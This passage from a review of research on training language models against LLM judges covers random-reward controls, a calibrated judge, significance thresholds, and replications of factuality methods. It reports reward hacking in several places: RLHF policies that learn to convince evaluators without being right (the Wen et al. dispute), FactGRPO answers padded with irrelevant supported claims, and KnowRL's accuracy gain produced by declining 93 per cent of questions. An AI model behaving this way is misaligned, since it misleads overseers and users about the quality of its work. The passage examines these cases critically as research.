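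The effect also occurs outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on synthetic arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, but some runs from late checkpoints reached high accuracy with random rewards. A model's susceptibility therefore depends on what it has already learned, and an experimenter can't infer it from the model's family.

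A gain on one starting model is thus weak evidence that a reward works, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families. This caution applies to the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues saw with majority voting, because they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On that model, majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points. The later collapse in their runs is not in doubt, since random rewards do not explain it.

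### A judge between the floor and the ceiling

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran both controls alongside two judges. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy with GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems. The main judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, it estimates the probability that the solution's final answer is right. The program runs the judge twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the results.

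The second judge uses the same underlying model and prompt but takes its probabilities from the next token, as Wang's judges did. It appears in the table as the ordinary judge.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 tokens |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 tokens |
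| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 tokens |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 tokens |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 tokens |

Before rounding, the calibrated judge's policy finished 4.00 points above the random-reward policy and the answer-key policy finished 4.10 points above it, so the judge's policy achieved 98 per cent of the answer-key policy's gain. That percentage is imprecise because the interval for the difference between the judge and the answer key runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points. At the lower end, with the other figures unchanged, the share would be 57 per cent.

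Answers grew just as much when the reward came from the answer key as when it came from the judge, and hardly at all with random rewards. The extra length was therefore probably part of learning to solve the problems, even though length growth is a common sign of reward hacking. Sharpening alone is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the policy solved 31 problems that the starting model had failed in all four attempts and lost only 15. With random rewards, the policy gained 25 and lost 22.

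This result is much better than Wang's policies achieved against their judges. The judge here had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy. Its AUC on the policy's answers was 0.956, while the best of Wang's judges reached 0.885. The low floor is also specific to this model and training recipe, so other experimenters can't use it for theirs. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, and they trained each policy only once.

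### Calibration during training

A judge is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of correct answers, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it scores near 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the judge's raw probability p with the formula

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556)))

A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The two constants in this conversion were estimated from 1,024 labelled answers by four other models and then frozen, so any later change in calibration came from the policy's answers.

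Calibration error uses ten bins of answers, sorted by score. It is the average absolute difference between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. The reward–truth gap is the average reward for all answers minus the share that are correct, so it needs no cut-off, unlike the judge–truth gap.

Suppose a judge gives 60 answers an average score of 0.9, and 80 per cent of them are right. It gives another 40 an average of 0.2, and 25 per cent of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The reward–truth gap is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.04, because scores that are too low partly offset scores that are too high.

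Over the 25,600 answers in each training run, the calibration error was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. Over all 100 steps, the reward–truth gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for the calibrated judge and between −0.09 and −0.13 for the ordinary one. Both judges were slightly too strict on average, and neither showed the growing overestimate that reward hacking would produce. But 100 steps is a short test compared with the 700 or more that Liu and colleagues' policies needed.

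Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained against the calibrated judge finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained against the ordinary judge, but the interval, −0.5 to 3.1, includes zero. One reason is that an error shared by all the answers in a group has no effect in GRPO. Even a perfectly calibrated judge can be useless for training. If 70 per cent of answers are right and the judge gives every answer 0.7, its calibration error is zero, but with no differences between scores the policy learns nothing.

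The calibrated judge ranked answers within groups better than the ordinary judge did. When only one of the eight answers in a group was correct, it ranked that answer first 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary judge and 12.5 per cent by chance. But in 57 per cent of groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could not help.

### Hard problems

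Agnihotri and Kapoor next trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. They added partial credit based on how far a solution got before the first error the judge found. After 50 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2 to 74.1 per cent with this reward and to 75.3 per cent with a reward based on the answer key. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but the model trained with the judge also learned more slowly on the training problems.

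The judge had become overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. With partial credit included, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. The judge accepted 9 to 10 per cent of wrong answers throughout, so the policy did not seem to be learning to exploit it.

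A change in the share of correct answers can produce this kind of error by itself. In the calibration data, 36 per cent of answers were correct, so the odds were 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. At 17 per cent the odds are 0.20, about 0.36 times as high. If the judge still tells right answers from wrong ones equally well, a score of 0.5 should then drop to about 0.27. By the same reasoning, the judge should be too strict on the full problem set, where the policy was right more often than the models in the calibration data.

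The researchers suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but they had not yet tried this. Using partial credit only for answers that the answer key marked wrong gave the highest accuracy, 75.7 per cent, but the lead over using the key alone was too small to be conclusive.

### How large a gain has to be

A test set is a sample of possible questions, so two equally good policies will usually get different scores. If a policy's accuracy is p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60 per cent accuracy on 200 questions, this gives

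√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

Comparing two policies on separate sets of this size multiplies the standard error by √2, to 4.9 points. A gain must exceed about 9.6 points (1.96 standard errors) to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Testing both policies on the same questions lowers the threshold, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If training corrects 20 of 200 answers and makes 10 others wrong, the gain is 5 points and the threshold is about 5.3, so the gain still falls just short.

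Agnihotri and Kapoor used 500 problems with four answers to each, which was enough to distinguish their judge from random rewards, with an interval of 2.05 to 6.05 points for the difference. They also tested one checkpoint twice and got 74.85 and 73.90 per cent, so they treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless the interval excludes zero.

None of these intervals covers differences between training runs, such as those Zhou saw with Gemma-3-12B, and adding test questions would not reveal them.

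### A dispute over misleading people

A control run can show that a reward caused an effect, but the effect may still depend on a fault elsewhere in the set-up. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that standard RLHF made policies better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the task. They presented this as an unintended result of ordinary practice, unlike the results of experiments with deliberately flawed rewards.

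In one task, the policy read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The judge was a reward model trained either for this task or on general human preferences. In the other task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

Other researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, later re-examined it in a post on an online forum. They reran the story task with the original code and the general reward model and, as in the paper, the judge's score rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of their answers. The checkpoint they were trained from already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

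The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the policy could read 4,096. According to a check with GPT-4o, most of the shortened stories no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story during training, so they could not penalise an invented quotation. A policy in this position can do little better than guess and make the guess sound convincing. The fault was milder in the programming task, where about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short.

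The follow-up researchers then gave both models the text they needed, switched to a policy that could read more text, and had it reason before answering. The judge's score and the accuracy now rose together. The researchers conclude that the missing text caused the reward hacking.

Their control supports a weaker conclusion. When they removed the text again but kept the newer policy and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as the judge's score rose. Removing the text clearly hurt accuracy, but the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference from the original result.

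The original researchers replied that widely used training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. They said they had withheld the story from the judge on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They still consider the finding an example of unintended deception, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

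The reply is a better defense of restricting what the judge sees than of restricting what the policy sees. It is realistic for a rater not to have read the story, and earlier studies of oversight used such raters, though the re-examiners point out that those raters had other aids. There is no similar reason to withhold most of the story from the policy, which then has no honest way to do well. The re-examiners also note that the paper did not mention either restriction.

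Neither side has repeated the human evaluations with a policy trained on complete stories. The original human results still apply to the policies that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear whether ordinary training produces such policies. The researchers who re-examined the work tested only one of the settings, and they accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead people.

### Repeating five methods for factual accuracy

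In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated five published methods for training models to make fewer false statements, and could not reproduce any of the published results in full. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved factual accuracy over the original model.

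One method, FactGRPO, splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against search results. With S supported claims out of a total of T, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T)

An LLM judge can add up to 0.1 for relevance. If a biography makes eight claims about its subject and four have support, it scores 4/9, or 0.44. Adding 12 true statements about something else raises the score to 16/21, or 0.76, even though the four unsupported claims remain.

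One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The policy wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the main part of the reward and zero for relevance.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, and answers with more irrelevant but supported claims did receive higher rewards. But the other methods that produce long answers included such claims about as often, and FactGRPO's average reward stayed nearly flat over 400 steps. The result shows a weakness that a policy could exploit, but it doesn't show that training increased the exploitation. The run was also only about a tenth as long as the published one, so it can't rule out the original gains.

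A repeat study of another method, KnowRL, reproduced its reported gain in accuracy but showed that the gain did not come from more correct answers. The published accuracy on short factual questions had risen from 1.92 to 4.56 per cent. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent. However, the measure leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, and the share of those had grown from 10 to 93 per cent. The number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

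The scores also depended on which model judged the answers. The researchers graded the answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, first with GPT-4o and then with gpt-oss-120b. Switching judges changed up to a third of the verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-4o | Accuracy according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
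| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

Changing the judge raised the untrained model's score by 5 points, more than the spread among the first four rows, and changed which method came first. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH appeared with both judges, so they don't depend on one judge's leniency. A reader who compares a published score from one judge with a new score from another could easily mistake the change of judge for progress.

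### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

A developer may try to avoid these problems by choosing the judge with the most accurate verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether such judges train better policies, using medical and scientific questions that each had a list of criteria. They trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and kept the judge models fixed, but varied whether the judges marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10.

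Training on ratings produced a better policy than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 23 per cent of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. But with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. They measured it as agreement with three stronger models.

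Ratings can help because they separate answers that true-or-false verdicts treat as equal. With five equally important criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, while ratings allow 51. If one answer deserves a 4 on a criterion and another a 7, a strict judge marks both false, so GRPO can't reinforce the better one more strongly. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. They can therefore be less accurate on average and still give the policy more to learn from, which fits the earlier finding that training is slow when rewards vary little.

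In other comparisons, more accurate judging methods also tended to produce better policies. When a judge assessed all the criteria in one response instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the policies trained against it did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can distort its verdict when the explanation comes first.

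The final grades in all these comparisons came from gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead. Policies often differed by only one or two points out of 100, so a small change in how that model grades could reverse some of the differences.
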